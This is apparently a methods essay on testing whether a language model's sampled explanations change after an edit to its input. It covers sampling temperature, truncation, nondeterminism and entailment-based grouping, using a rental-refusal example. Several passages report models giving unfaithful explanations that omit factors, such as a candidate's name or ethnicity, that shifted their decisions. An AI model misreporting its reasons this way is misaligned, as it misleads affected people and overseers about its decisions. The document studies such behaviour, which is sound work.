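# Deciding whether a sampled free-text explanation has changed after an input edit

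## Why one explanation before the edit and one after it are not enough

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. After a model answers a question or a case, people often ask it why it gave that answer. An explanation here is the free text the model writes in reply. A reason is a consideration that the explanation offers for the answer, regardless of wording, so "the applicant earns too little" and "income falls short of the rent" give the same reason. One explanation may give several reasons.

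An explanation can leave out something that mattered. Suppose a model refuses a rental application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. The application also names the applicant's employer, which the explanation does not mention, so a reader cannot tell from the explanation whether the employer affected the decision. The obvious way to find out is to edit the input by changing only the employer, then ask the model again and compare the explanations. If the stated reason changes with the employer, it depends on a detail that the explanation does not cite.

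In hiring decisions, what a model says about a candidate can shift after an edit to a detail it doesn't mention. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether to interview candidates for an information technology job. They changed only the candidate's name, to suggest a man or a woman, Black or White. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their written reasoning on such tasks. Yet across 500 runs for each résumé and name, some considerations came up more often for a Black woman than for a White man, and the difference in frequency correlated with a consideration's effect on the decision. The correlation was modest (r = 0.25), and the eight prompts were ones on which the model's decisions varied. The texts were also reasoning written before the answer, which differs slightly from an explanation requested afterward.

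### An explanation is one draw from a distribution

Macar and colleagues needed hundreds of runs because a model that explains the same answer twice will often write two different texts. Each text is a sample from an explanation distribution, which gives the probability that a model, at fixed settings, would write each possible explanation of its answer to one input. (One of those settings is the sampling temperature. Raising it makes the choice of each next token more spread out.) Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, define the general version, for outputs of any sort, as p_x(y), the probability that the model writes text y when it receives input x. We can only sample from such a distribution, not write it out in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^235 different texts of 50 tokens.

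The explanations sampled before and after an edit are therefore single draws, which may come from the same distribution or from different ones. Rauba and colleagues point out that any difference between two such draws could come from randomness alone. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) apply this point to models' explanations of their own answers and conclude that evaluators should not treat the output of a single run as definitive.

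Explanations of the same decision can differ in the reasons they give as well as in their wording. When several reasons are each enough for a refusal, a model can correctly cite one in one run and another in the next. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails under US rules for two separate reasons, because its assets exceed the limit and because it owns a suitable home. The model Gemma-4-12B explained the denial by the assets alone. Such overlap is normal under these rules. In the paper's version of them, 2,292 combinations of facts lead to denial, and 2,204 of those supply at least two reasons, though the proportion among real applicants may differ. In that study the rules make the decision and the model only explains it, whereas in the rental example the model does both. In either setting, a change from citing assets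 to citing home ownership between two runs would not by itself be evidence that anything in the application had changed.

### The counterfactual test

The practice of editing an input and then inspecting the explanation owes much to the counterfactual test that Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They insert a word or short run of words into the input. If the model's prediction changes, they check whether the explanation of the new prediction mentions the inserted text. If it does not, they count the explanation as unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect what led the model to its prediction.

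In one example from Atanasova and colleagues, a model had to say whether a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument entails the sentence "A tall person in a suit", contradicts it or leaves it open. The model answered that it was open, since not all men are tall. When the sentence was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to contradiction and explained, "A man is not a tall person." The added colour had changed the prediction, but the explanation did not mention it. Using both random insertions and insertions from a trained editing model, Atanasova and colleagues found failures of this kind in as many as 59% of the test items on one dataset.

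The check was defined in terms of meaning but computed by string matching, which detects the inserted word but misses any paraphrase of it. One author read the results for 800 test items and found no paraphrases. That was reassuring for the models tested, which were versions of T5-base, small by present standards. The explanations in one of the three training datasets were also so formulaic that a list of templates covered 97.4% of them. The finding is much less reassuring for a current model, which could refer to an employer as "a young company with uncertain prospects" without naming it.

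Atanasova and colleagues warn that an inserted word might work by shifting the model's focus to other parts of the input, and that an explanation that omits the word may still report other factors truthfully. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

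The test has more basic gaps as a way to detect a changed reason. It checks only the explanation given after the edit and never compares it with the one given before. It doesn't include repeated sampling. It also depends on a changed prediction, so if the model refuses the rental application whoever the employer is, there is nothing to check. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test for models that read images. In that version, an example lowers the score only if the prediction changes and the explanation omits the edit, so a model whose predictions never change scores a perfect 1.

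Wang and Atanasova (2025) still used string matching in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. They generated 20 edits for each of 3,000 test items and searched the explanations for the inserted word. They decoded greedily, always taking the most probable next token, so the model produced one explanation per input. For one of their baselines they sampled 20 explanations, but scored only the one closest to the average meaning of the set. They found that explanations failed less often as they grew longer through rounds of revision. Some of this may be real improvement, but a longer text also has more chances to contain any given word, and string matching cannot distinguish a word mentioned in passing from one offered as a reason.

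### The rental application in numbers

To see how badly a comparison of two single explanations can go, suppose that the model refuses the rental application every time, before and after the edit to the employer, so that only the explanations can change. Suppose also that each explanation gives exactly one reason. The reason share of, say, low income is the proportion of explanations sampled from one input that give low income as the reason. Let the shares, over a very large number of samples, be these:

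| Reason | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Short job history | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For simplicity, we count "other" as one reason. We also need a sameness judge, which is a person or tool that decides whether two explanations give the same reason. The judge could be a human reader, a language model, a model trained to recognise entailment or paraphrase, or a threshold on a numerical measure of similarity. We assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

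Take two explanations of the unedited application. They agree if both cite income, both cite job history or both cite the other reason:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

Now take one explanation from before the edit and one from after it:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37

An investigator who samples one explanation before the edit and one after, and reports a change whenever the reasons differ, will therefore report a change 54% of the time when there was no edit and 63% of the time when the edit swapped the two main reasons. A single comparison thus provides little evidence either way. If the investigator initially gave a shift of this size a 50% probability, a pair that disagrees raises it to about 54%, and a pair that agrees lowers it to about 45%. Even the pair that seems most telling, with income cited before and job history after, occurs in 18% of comparisons without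 an edit (0.6 × 0.3) and 36% of comparisons with this edit.

A real change can even make a single pair of explanations less likely to differ. Suppose that after an edit the model cites income every time. The change is large, yet one explanation from before the edit and one from after it agree with probability 0.6, so the investigator would report a change in only 40% of comparisons, less often than with no edit. This happens because the chance of disagreement depends on how varied the reasons are before and after the edit, as well as on how much the edit changed them.

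The investigator lacks a resampling baseline, a measure of how much explanations differ across repeated samples from the same unedited input. Here that baseline is the 54%. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used such a baseline in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, though for verdicts rather than explanations. They had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and noticed that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as evidence that it must predate language models. So they replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. For three leading models, the edit changed at most four of the 190 verdicts on either question (who wrote the prose, and who had the ideas), no more than rerunning the same prompt did. Without the rerun, those changes would have looked like an effect of the date. But with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 30 verdicts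 about the ideas changed, 29 of them toward AI, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The comparison also needs a control edit, which is an edit that should not matter, such as a rewording, to show how much any edit at all shifts the explanations. Rerunning the unedited prompt does not reveal this sensitivity to surface form, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can be enough to change a model's output.

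The investigator's rule has a false alarm rate of 54% and a power of 63%, where power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when there is one. Researchers commonly want a false alarm rate of 5%. Reaching that rate takes many explanations from each side and a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. One such test, the permutation test, obtains its p-value by shuffling the before and after labels many times. Counting the explanations by reason shows the change more clearly than comparing them in pairs. Out of 100 pairs, an average of 54 would disagree without the edit and 63 with it, while counting the reasons in the same explanations would show mentions of income falling from 60 to 30 on average.

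### Four questions in "has it changed?"

More samples do not help much if it is unclear what they should establish. "Has the explanation changed?" can mean at least four things:

1. Is there any difference at all between the two distributions of text?
2. Have the reason shares moved?
3. Is the most common reason a different one?
4. Has a particular factor, such as the employer, begun or ceased to be mentioned?

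In the rental example, the text distribution and the shares have changed, and job history has replaced income as the most common reason, but the explanations still never mention the employer. Other edits to the same application could produce other combinations of changes. Each row below starts from the original shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with no mention of the employer.

| After the edit | Any difference in text | Shares moved | New most common reason | Employer newly mentioned |
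|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares become 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shares become 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Same shares, but "earnings" replaces "income" | yes | no | no | no |
| Same shares, but some texts name the employer in passing | yes | no | no | yes |

If the most common reason changes, the shares must have changed, and if the shares or mentions change, the text must have changed. The reverse is not true in either case. In particular, the text can change in ways that have nothing to do with reasons. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which a model may write with different probabilities although the advice is the same. Macar and colleagues found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in a model's reasoning when the prompt contained a hint about the answer. This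 is a real change in the distribution of text, even though "Wait" is not one of the model's reasons.

The last row of the table matters for the counterfactual test because string matching would count those explanations as mentioning the employer, although none of them gives the employer as a reason. The first row matters for anyone who wants to know whether the employer influences the stated reason. A search for the employer's name would find nothing before or after the edit, but the share of refusals attributed to low income fell by half, so this reader needs to compare how often each reason is given. A landlord's lawyer who wants to know what a typical rejected applicant will read might care only about the most common reason. In the second row, that reason stays the same after the edit, although the share of explanations citing income drops by ten percentage points.

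## How sampling temperature and other noise create or hide a change

The reason shares in the rental example (income 0.6, job history 0.3, other 0.1) are for one model at one set of settings. At a lower sampling temperature, the same model would explain the same refusal with different shares. An edit that shifts the shares a little at one temperature may shift them a lot at another, or not at all. Measuring how much an edit changed the stated reasons therefore requires knowing how the settings affect the shares.

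### What temperature does to one token

Let q(x) be the probability that a model gives token x at a certain step. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, give the usual formula for the adjusted probability at temperature T:

q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary, so the adjusted probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. When T is below 1, the exponent exceeds 1 and shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so the most likely tokens gain probability. As T approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most likely token, and software treats T = 0 as greedy decoding. When T is above 1, the probabilities even out, and as T grows without limit every token becomes equally likely.

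The model applies the formula separately at each step, to one token in one context, so temperature acts on individual tokens rather than on whole explanations or reasons. Its effect on reason shares depends on how the reasons are spread over tokens. The simplest case is when a single token determines the reason.

### When one token settles the reason

Suppose every explanation opens with "The applicant's", the next token is either "income" or "job", and later tokens affect only the wording. Each reason's share is then the probability of its token. A reason with share p at T = 1 has, at temperature T, a share of p^(1/T) divided by the sum of p^(1/T) over all reasons.

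Consider two edits. A near-even edit moves the income share from 0.55 to 0.45 at T = 1. A lopsided edit moves it from 0.9 to 0.6. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the near-even income share before the edit becomes 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.3025 / 0.505, or about 0.60. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

| Temperature | Near-even edit: income share | Difference | Lopsided edit: income share | Difference |
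|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.46 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.525 → 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.75 → 0.55 | 0.20 |

At T = 1, the lopsided edit has three times the effect of the near-even one. At T = 0, the lopsided edit has no visible effect, while the near-even edit looks like a complete reversal.

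The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of income against job history to the power 1/T, which divides their logarithm by T. The near-even edit takes the odds from 1.22 to 0.82, and the lopsided edit takes them from 9 to 1.5, a shift more than four times as large on the logarithmic scale. Lowering the temperature multiplies both logarithmic shifts by the same factor. But at T = 0 only crossing odds of 1 matters, and only the near-even edit does that.

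Greedy decoding therefore exaggerates an edit that changes which of several nearly tied reasons is most common, and it hides an edit that leaves the most common reason in place. In this idealised setting, an investigator can use it to learn whether the most common reason has changed, but not how far the shares have moved. The employer edit that swaps income and job history would look like a complete change, while the milder edit that lowers income from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises job history to 0.4 would not show up. Taking more greedy samples does not help, since they are nearly copies of one another. A statistical test could find an overwhelming difference between 50 greedy explanations on each side, and that difference would be real for the model at T = 0, but the underlying shift might be only ten percentage points. A harmless rewording can just as easily change the most common reason when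 the top reasons are nearly tied.

High temperature shrinks the difference in both of these cases, but it can also enlarge a difference. If an edit raises a rare reason's share from 0.01 to 0.04, then at T = 2 the shares are about 0.09 and 0.17, so the difference grows from 0.03 to 0.08. At T = 0.5, the same reason would appear in fewer than one explanation in 500, both before and after the edit. An investigator looking for a rare reason might therefore prefer a high temperature, if it had no other effects.

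### When several tokens lead to the same reason

Real explanations rarely depend on a single token. Suppose a model can write four short explanations of a refusal: "Income is too low" with probability 0.4, and "Short job history", "Recently hired" and "Two months in post" with probability 0.2 each. The last three are all about job history, which makes it the more common reason, with a total probability of 0.6. But each explanation begins with a different token, and "Income" is the most likely first token, so greedy decoding always gives income as the reason.

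Now change only the phrasing. Let the three explanations about job history be "Job history is short", "Job began recently" and "Job is two months old", again with probability 0.2 each. They share a first token, which has probability 0.6, and greedy decoding now gives job history every time. The reasons and their shares at T = 1 are the same as before, yet the income share at other temperatures is quite different:

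| Temperature | Income share, different first tokens | Income share, shared first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Greedy decoding can therefore lead an investigator to report a new reason when an edit has changed only the wording. In the version with different first tokens, an edit might lead the model to favor one phrasing of the job-history reason, so that the probabilities of its three phrasings go from 0.2 each to 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05. Each reason's share at T = 1 stays the same, but greedy decoding switches from income to job history. High temperatures distort the shares in the opposite direction, favoring a reason with many possible openings over a reason with few.

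High temperature also adds noise to the wording at every token, including the many unrelated to the reason. Verine and colleagues point out that grammar and sense rule out most tokens in most contexts, but a model gives every token some probability. Raising the temperature moves probability toward the tokens that should be ruled out. In one of their examples, 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 100 are acceptable at a certain position, and the model puts 15% of its probability on the other 80. By the formula, that 15% becomes 46% at T = 2. With a more realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 of them equally likely and acceptable, even 0.1% of probability spread evenly over the rest would grow to 61%. An even spread is the worst case, so real models should do better, but an explanation has dozens of positions where the model could sample an unacceptable token.

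Verine and colleagues found that raising the temperature often fails to increase coverage, meaning how much of a reference set of plausible texts a model's own texts span. In the simplified case they worked out, coverage commonly rises with temperature up to a point, then falls, and ends up lower than it was at T = 1. Their reference set is human-like text rather than the reasons behind a decision, so the result applies only loosely to whether a higher temperature brings out more of the reasons a model might give. Still, explanations sampled at T = 2 are likely to differ mostly in wording, some of it garbled, and any sameness judge will have trouble sorting the garbled ones.

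### Truncation can delete a rare reason

Many systems limit this damage by discarding unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, for example, it removes the least likely tokens, which together hold at most 10% of the probability.

This tail may contain a reason. Suppose again that one token settles the reason, and that the model assigns the employer a probability of 0.08 before an edit and 0.12 after it, with the rest going to income. Before the edit, income alone has probability 0.92, which is above 0.9, so the software discards the employer and no explanation cites it. After the edit, income has probability 0.88, which is below 0.9, so the software keeps the employer, and 12% of explanations cite it. A rise of four percentage points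 then looks like the arrival of a new reason. If the edit had instead doubled the employer's probability from 0.04 to 0.08, no explanation would have cited the employer before or after the edit.

Truncation is thus especially risky when the question is whether explanations have started or stopped mentioning a particular factor. Many implementations apply temperature before truncation, and at T = 0.5 the employer's probability of 0.12 shrinks to about 0.02, which top-p truncation at 0.9 would then delete. Setting p to 1 switches top-p truncation off, as Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) did in *ReasonBENCH*, their study of how much models' results vary from run to run. This also brings back the tail of garbled text, though that tail is usually small at T = 1 or below.

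### Temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Even under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice, the same input often produces different explanations. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up a great many numbers to score each token, and the order can vary between calls with the same input.

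Batching can change a model's output even when the input stays the same. A provider's server processes requests from several users at once, and the number of requests in a batch can affect how the hardware divides up the sums, which can slightly change the results. Another possible cause is expert routing. Some models consist partly of many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert, and in some designs other users' tokens in the same batch can fill an expert's capacity. When the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, any of these differences may reverse their order, and all the text after that point may then differ.

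Longer outputs are more likely to diverge between repeated calls. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of coming out differently on a second call, two explanations of 100 tokens would diverge somewhere about 10% of the time. Most of these divergences would presumably affect only the wording.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, measured how often a model's answer changes at temperature 0. They had models read short descriptions of emergency patients and assign each an urgency level from 1 to 5. They sent 500 randomly chosen descriptions to Gemini-3-Flash twice with the same settings and obtained 499 usable pairs. The level changed in two pairs (0.4%, 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 1.4%), by one step each time. The measurement covers one model on one serving system, and only the urgency level, which has five possible values, not the accompanying justification.

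Figures in the same paper suggest much more noise in other models. To study gender bias, Young and Matthews prepared two versions of each description that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. In their blind condition, they removed the name, age and gender and replaced gendered pronouns. By their account, this leaves the two versions identical, so sending both amounts to sending one prompt twice. At temperature 0, the urgency level still differed between the two versions in 0.5% of pairs for Gemini-3-Flash, 4.8% for GPT-4.1-Nano, 11.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 13.5% for Mistral-Small-3.2 and 63.5% for Nemotron-3-Super. Young and Matthews report these rates as results of a bias-reduction method. If the blinded prompts were identical, the rates also measure repeat-call noise, and 0.4% is far from typical.

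DeepSeek-V3.1's results show how easily such noise can be mistaken for the effect of an edit. Its level differed in 12.0% of pairs with the names and genders visible and in 11.9% without them, so the rate of disagreement showed almost no effect. But with the genders visible, pairs in which the woman received the less urgent level outnumbered the reverse by 2.15 to 1, compared with a ratio of 1.00 in the blind condition. The edit therefore affected the direction of the differences while barely changing how many there were.

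### Two experiments in which temperature made little difference

Potatmitis and colleagues tested directly whether random sampling explains the variation between runs. They used GPT-4.1 Nano with three problem-solving strategies, each of which calls the model many times, on three tasks: arithmetic puzzles, science problems and writing sonnets. They ran each combination repeatedly at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. If sampling were the main source of variation, the scores at temperature 0 should have bunched tightly together. Instead, the spread of the middle half of the scores was about as wide at 0 as at 0.7, and in several combinations wider. (Two of the nine combinations could not show anything, since one always scored perfectly and the other always scored zero.)

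Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that token sampling does not fully explain the variation in their results. They suggest batching, other infrastructure differences, expert routing and randomness in the strategies themselves as possible causes, but they did not test any of these, so their experiment does not show how much each contributes. It also does not show that temperature is irrelevant to explanations. The scores are totals over many problems, and a strategy that searches through dozens of intermediate steps can magnify one small divergence, while a single request for an explanation involves no such search. The experiment does show that setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee stable results, at least for a small model in a complicated system.

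Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, come closer to explanations. They asked seven models to predict, for example, whether a person of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000, and then to revise the input so that their own prediction would change. Such a revision is a kind of explanation because it indicates what input would have led to a different prediction. They then checked whether the revision changed the model's prediction. They ran the experiment at temperatures 0 and 1.0 and report minimal difference in the aggregate results.

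Their figures mostly support this. When they asked for the smallest revision that would work, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 15.2% of the income cases at temperature 0 and 15.5% at 1.0. The success rate changed by less than three percentage points in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. These exclude OpenAI's o3, which runs only at temperature 1 and so has the same figures in both sets of results. The average change was 2.7 points, and the rises and falls almost cancelled out. The larger changes included Gemma 2 27B, which fell from 50.0% to 37.2% on income, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rose from 18.4% to 24.6% on house prices.

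This is evidence against temperature dominating everything a model reports about itself. A study that averages over many inputs may well reach the same conclusion at either setting. But each of these success rates is an average over 1,600 or more inputs, and it records only whether a revision worked. A model could suggest a higher age in one run and a better education in the next, and succeed equally often. An investigator with one rental application is asking about this variation, which the average removes. Averaging over many applications can also hide opposite changes on different applications.

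### Both sides need the same settings

Suppose an edit does nothing, but an investigator samples explanations at T = 1 before it and at T = 0.5 after it. In the idealised case, the rental shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Mentions of income would rise by 18 percentage points, and the least common reason would almost disappear. The investigator could not distinguish this shift from a real effect of the edit with any test on the explanations.

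Leaving the temperature unset can mean that different models are sampled at different temperatures. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models attach to words such as "likely". They used each provider's default temperature because that is what most people encounter, but caution that defaults are not standardised across providers. This makes it unsafe to compare how strongly two models respond to an edit, because a model with a lower default could look more or less sensitive for that reason alone. Before-and-after comparisons within one model are safer, provided its default stays the same.

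The prompt can also affect how much a model's answers vary. Petridis and colleagues sent each question ten times, with and without a request for a short explanation. Asking for the explanation generally reduced the variation in a model's numerical answers, though it increased the differences between models. If an investigator asks for the answer and explanation together for one version of the input, but asks for the explanation after the answer for the other, the change in prompting may account for part of any difference.

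The company that serves the model can also affect the results. Young and Matthews ran their main experiment with Gemini-3-Flash on one cloud service and some follow-up tests on another. In the main experiment, changing both the name and the gender altered the urgency level in 11.7% of pairs. In the follow-up tests, changing only the gender altered it in 19.2% and changing only the name in 18.5%. Oddly, each change had more effect alone than the two had together. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which stayed on one service throughout, the figures were 12.0% for both changes, 11.0% for gender alone and 9.9% for name alone. A difference between the services could explain the Gemini pattern, if the urgency levels for the original descriptions came from the main experiment. There may be other explanations, such as an interaction between names and genders, but running every test on one service would rule out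 a difference between services.

Random seeds, which are meant to make a program's random choices repeatable, are of limited help. Potatmitis and colleagues note that most of the providers they used do not let users set a seed, and that even a provider that accepts one does not guarantee identical outputs after changes to its infrastructure. A simple precaution is to alternate between the unedited and edited applications, instead of sampling all the "before" explanations on Monday and all the "after" explanations on Friday. If the provider changes something partway through, the change then affects both sets about equally.

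The distribution of explanations is defined only for particular sampling settings, so the natural choice of temperature is the one the landlord's software uses. If that is temperature 0, applicants read the greedy explanations, and a complete reversal at temperature 0 is a real change for them. For studying how much probability the model gives each reason, T = 1 without truncation is better, because the samples then follow the model's own probabilities.

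### How much of the variation is wording?

Even with constant settings, the wording will vary at any temperature above 0, and the reasons may too. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much variation disappears when a model cannot word its explanation freely. The models either recommended a financial adviser for a client with an 18-field profile or rated how risky a prompt was, with eight categories of risk. In both tasks, they also listed, in order, the three factors that had influenced them most.

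Pawar and colleagues compared two otherwise matched prompts, one that let the model name the factors in its own words and one that required it to choose them from a fixed list of fields or categories. They resubmitted the same input and measured the share of the three positions whose text changed, which they call positional instability. For the choice of adviser, the average fell from 0.929 with free wording to 0.235 with the fixed list, and for the risk ratings it fell from 0.858 to 0.240. The paper's main experiments ran at temperature 0. If this comparison did too, the free text was very unstable even under greedy decoding.

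Much of the free-text figure probably reflects differences in wording, because the measure compares text, not meaning. It would count "investible assets" in one run and "money available to invest" in the next as a change. The measure also counts changes in order. If a model names the same three factors but swaps the first two, two of the three positions change. Such swaps in about 35% of repeats would be enough to produce the entire 0.235, even with no new factors.

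The drop cannot all be attributed to wording, however, because a list limits what a model can say as well as how it can say it. Each of the risky prompts contained only three or four of the eight kinds of risk, which left few plausible candidates for three places. Seeing the list may also steer the model toward certain factors and so make its choices more consistent. If so, wording accounts for less than the full drop of about 0.69 in the adviser task. Pawar and colleagues stress that reproducible factors need not be the ones that drove the decision.

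The investigator of the rental application could borrow their method and ask the model to choose its reason from the fields on the form. Explanations would then be easy to count, and paraphrase would no longer add noise. But the list would have to include the employer, so it would show the model a factor that it never mentions when it writes freely. The model also couldn't give a reason that combines several fields or goes beyond them. Rejected applicants receive free text, so the investigator needs some way to recognise the same reason in different words to find out whether the reasons in that text have changed.

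## Judging sameness with entailment models, paraphrase models and embeddings

Sorting a few hundred explanations by reason is slow by hand, so an investigator will want a program to do most of it. Three kinds of model are small enough for the job. A natural-language-inference model predicts whether one text follows from another. A paraphrase classifier predicts whether two texts mean the same thing. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that can be compared with another text's list. Researchers built all three for other purposes, and each makes different mistakes on explanations.

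Four explanations of the refused rental application will serve as examples:

- A: "The applicant's income is too low for the rent."
- B: "The rent is more than the applicant's earnings can support."
- C: "The applicant's income is too low for the rent, and her job history is too short."
- D: "The applicant's job history is too short."

A and B give low income as the reason, D gives a short job history, and C gives both.

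### Entailment in both directions

A natural-language-inference model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" means that it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" means neither. To compare A with B, the investigator runs the model with A as the premise and B as the hypothesis, then swaps them. A and B imply each other, since if the income is too low for the rent, the rent is more than the earnings can support, and vice versa. A model that works well should therefore output "entailment" both times, and the pair then counts as the same. For A and D it should output "neutral" both times, since a person with a low income may have a long job history.

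Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this two-way test to sort a language model's answers to factual questions. They ran it with a version of DeBERTa trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with these three labels. They put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris." alone is not a claim and so cannot entail "The capital of France is Paris." An investigator could likewise put "Why was the application refused?" in front of each explanation, which would help a fragment such as "Insufficient income" match a full sentence.

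Kuhn and colleagues used a greedy procedure to form groups from pairwise tests. The first text starts a group, and the program compares each later text with the first member of each existing group in turn. The text joins the first group for which the two-way test succeeds, or starts a new group if the test fails for all of them. With 100 explanations from before the edit, 100 from after it and three groups, this takes fewer than 600 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 19,900.

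Kuhn and colleagues wanted the groups in order to calculate semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when the three texts are counted separately and 0.33 when the two Paris answers are grouped. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, one can use the fraction of samples in each group instead. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) call this version discrete semantic entropy in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. High semantic entropy suggests that the model's answer is likely to be wrong.

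However, semantic entropy is a poor way to detect a changed reason. With the original rental shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 0.90. It stays the same after the employer edit swaps the shares for income and job history, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which reason has which share. The investigator needs to know how many explanations fall into each group before and after the edit.

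Kuhn and colleagues checked the two-way test against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two datasets. It was right in 92.7% of cases for trivia questions and about 95% for questions about a given passage. These figures may overstate the test's accuracy. When they sampled ten answers to each passage question from a larger model, the answers formed fewer than two groups on average, so a judge that labelled every pair "same" would probably have scored well too. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words, and the test was right in only 61 of 100 hand-labelled cases.

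### Added details and mixed reasons

Answers to trivia questions are a few words long, but explanations can run to several sentences, and length is a problem for two-way entailment. C entails A, but A does not entail C because A leaves out the job history, so the test counts them as different even though both cite income. A harmless detail can have the same effect. "The applicant earns $2,400 a month, which is too low for the rent" entails A, but A does not entail that sentence because A does not include the $2,400 figure.

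Inference models can give low similarity scores even to short answers that mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Inference models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29. The average was 0.27 when one answer was a full sentence and the other just the name.

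Loosening the test creates different errors. If entailment in one direction is enough, C matches both A and D, which suggests that income and job history are the same reason. If the texts only have to avoid contradicting each other, A matches D directly, because a low income and a short job history are compatible. Most reasons for refusing an application are compatible, so this test would put nearly every explanation in one group.

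Explanations that give several reasons are also hard to group, because each text can belong to only one group. Three reasons can occur in seven combinations and five reasons in 31, and a strict test treats each combination as a separate meaning. Suppose that before the edit, half of the explanations cite only income and half cite both income and job history, while after the edit all of them cite both. The group that cites only income disappears. An investigator who labelled that group "income" would report that the model had stopped citing income, although every explanation still does. Only the share of explanations citing job history changed, rising from 0.5 to 1.

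One way around both problems is to test entailment in only one direction, from every explanation to every statement in a fixed list, such as "The application was refused because the applicant's income is too low" and "The application was refused because the applicant's job history is too short". C then counts toward both reasons, extra details don't affect the result, and the reason shares may add up to more than 1. The statements need the word "because", since "Her income is low, but it is her job history that rules her out" entails that her income is low but not that low income is why the model refused.

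The investigator must write the list before counting, ideally after reading a sample of explanations for both the unedited and edited applications. A list drawn only from the unedited application would miss a reason that the edit introduced. The accuracy figures above do not apply to this use of an inference model, so the investigator should label some explanations by hand and check how often the model's labels match.

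### Groups that depend on the order of the texts

If one text means the same as another, and that one means the same as a third, all three should mean the same. Mathematicians call a relation with this property transitive. The output of a sameness judge often lacks it, because small differences add up. Take three more explanations:

- E: "Her income is too low."
- F: "Her income is too low for this rent."
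- G: "Her income is less than three times the rent."

A somewhat lenient judge might accept E and F as the same, and F and G as the same, but not E and G. Greedy grouping then gives different results for different orders:

| Order of the texts | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| E, F, G | E and F; G |
| F, E, G | E, F and G |
| G, E, F | F and G; E |

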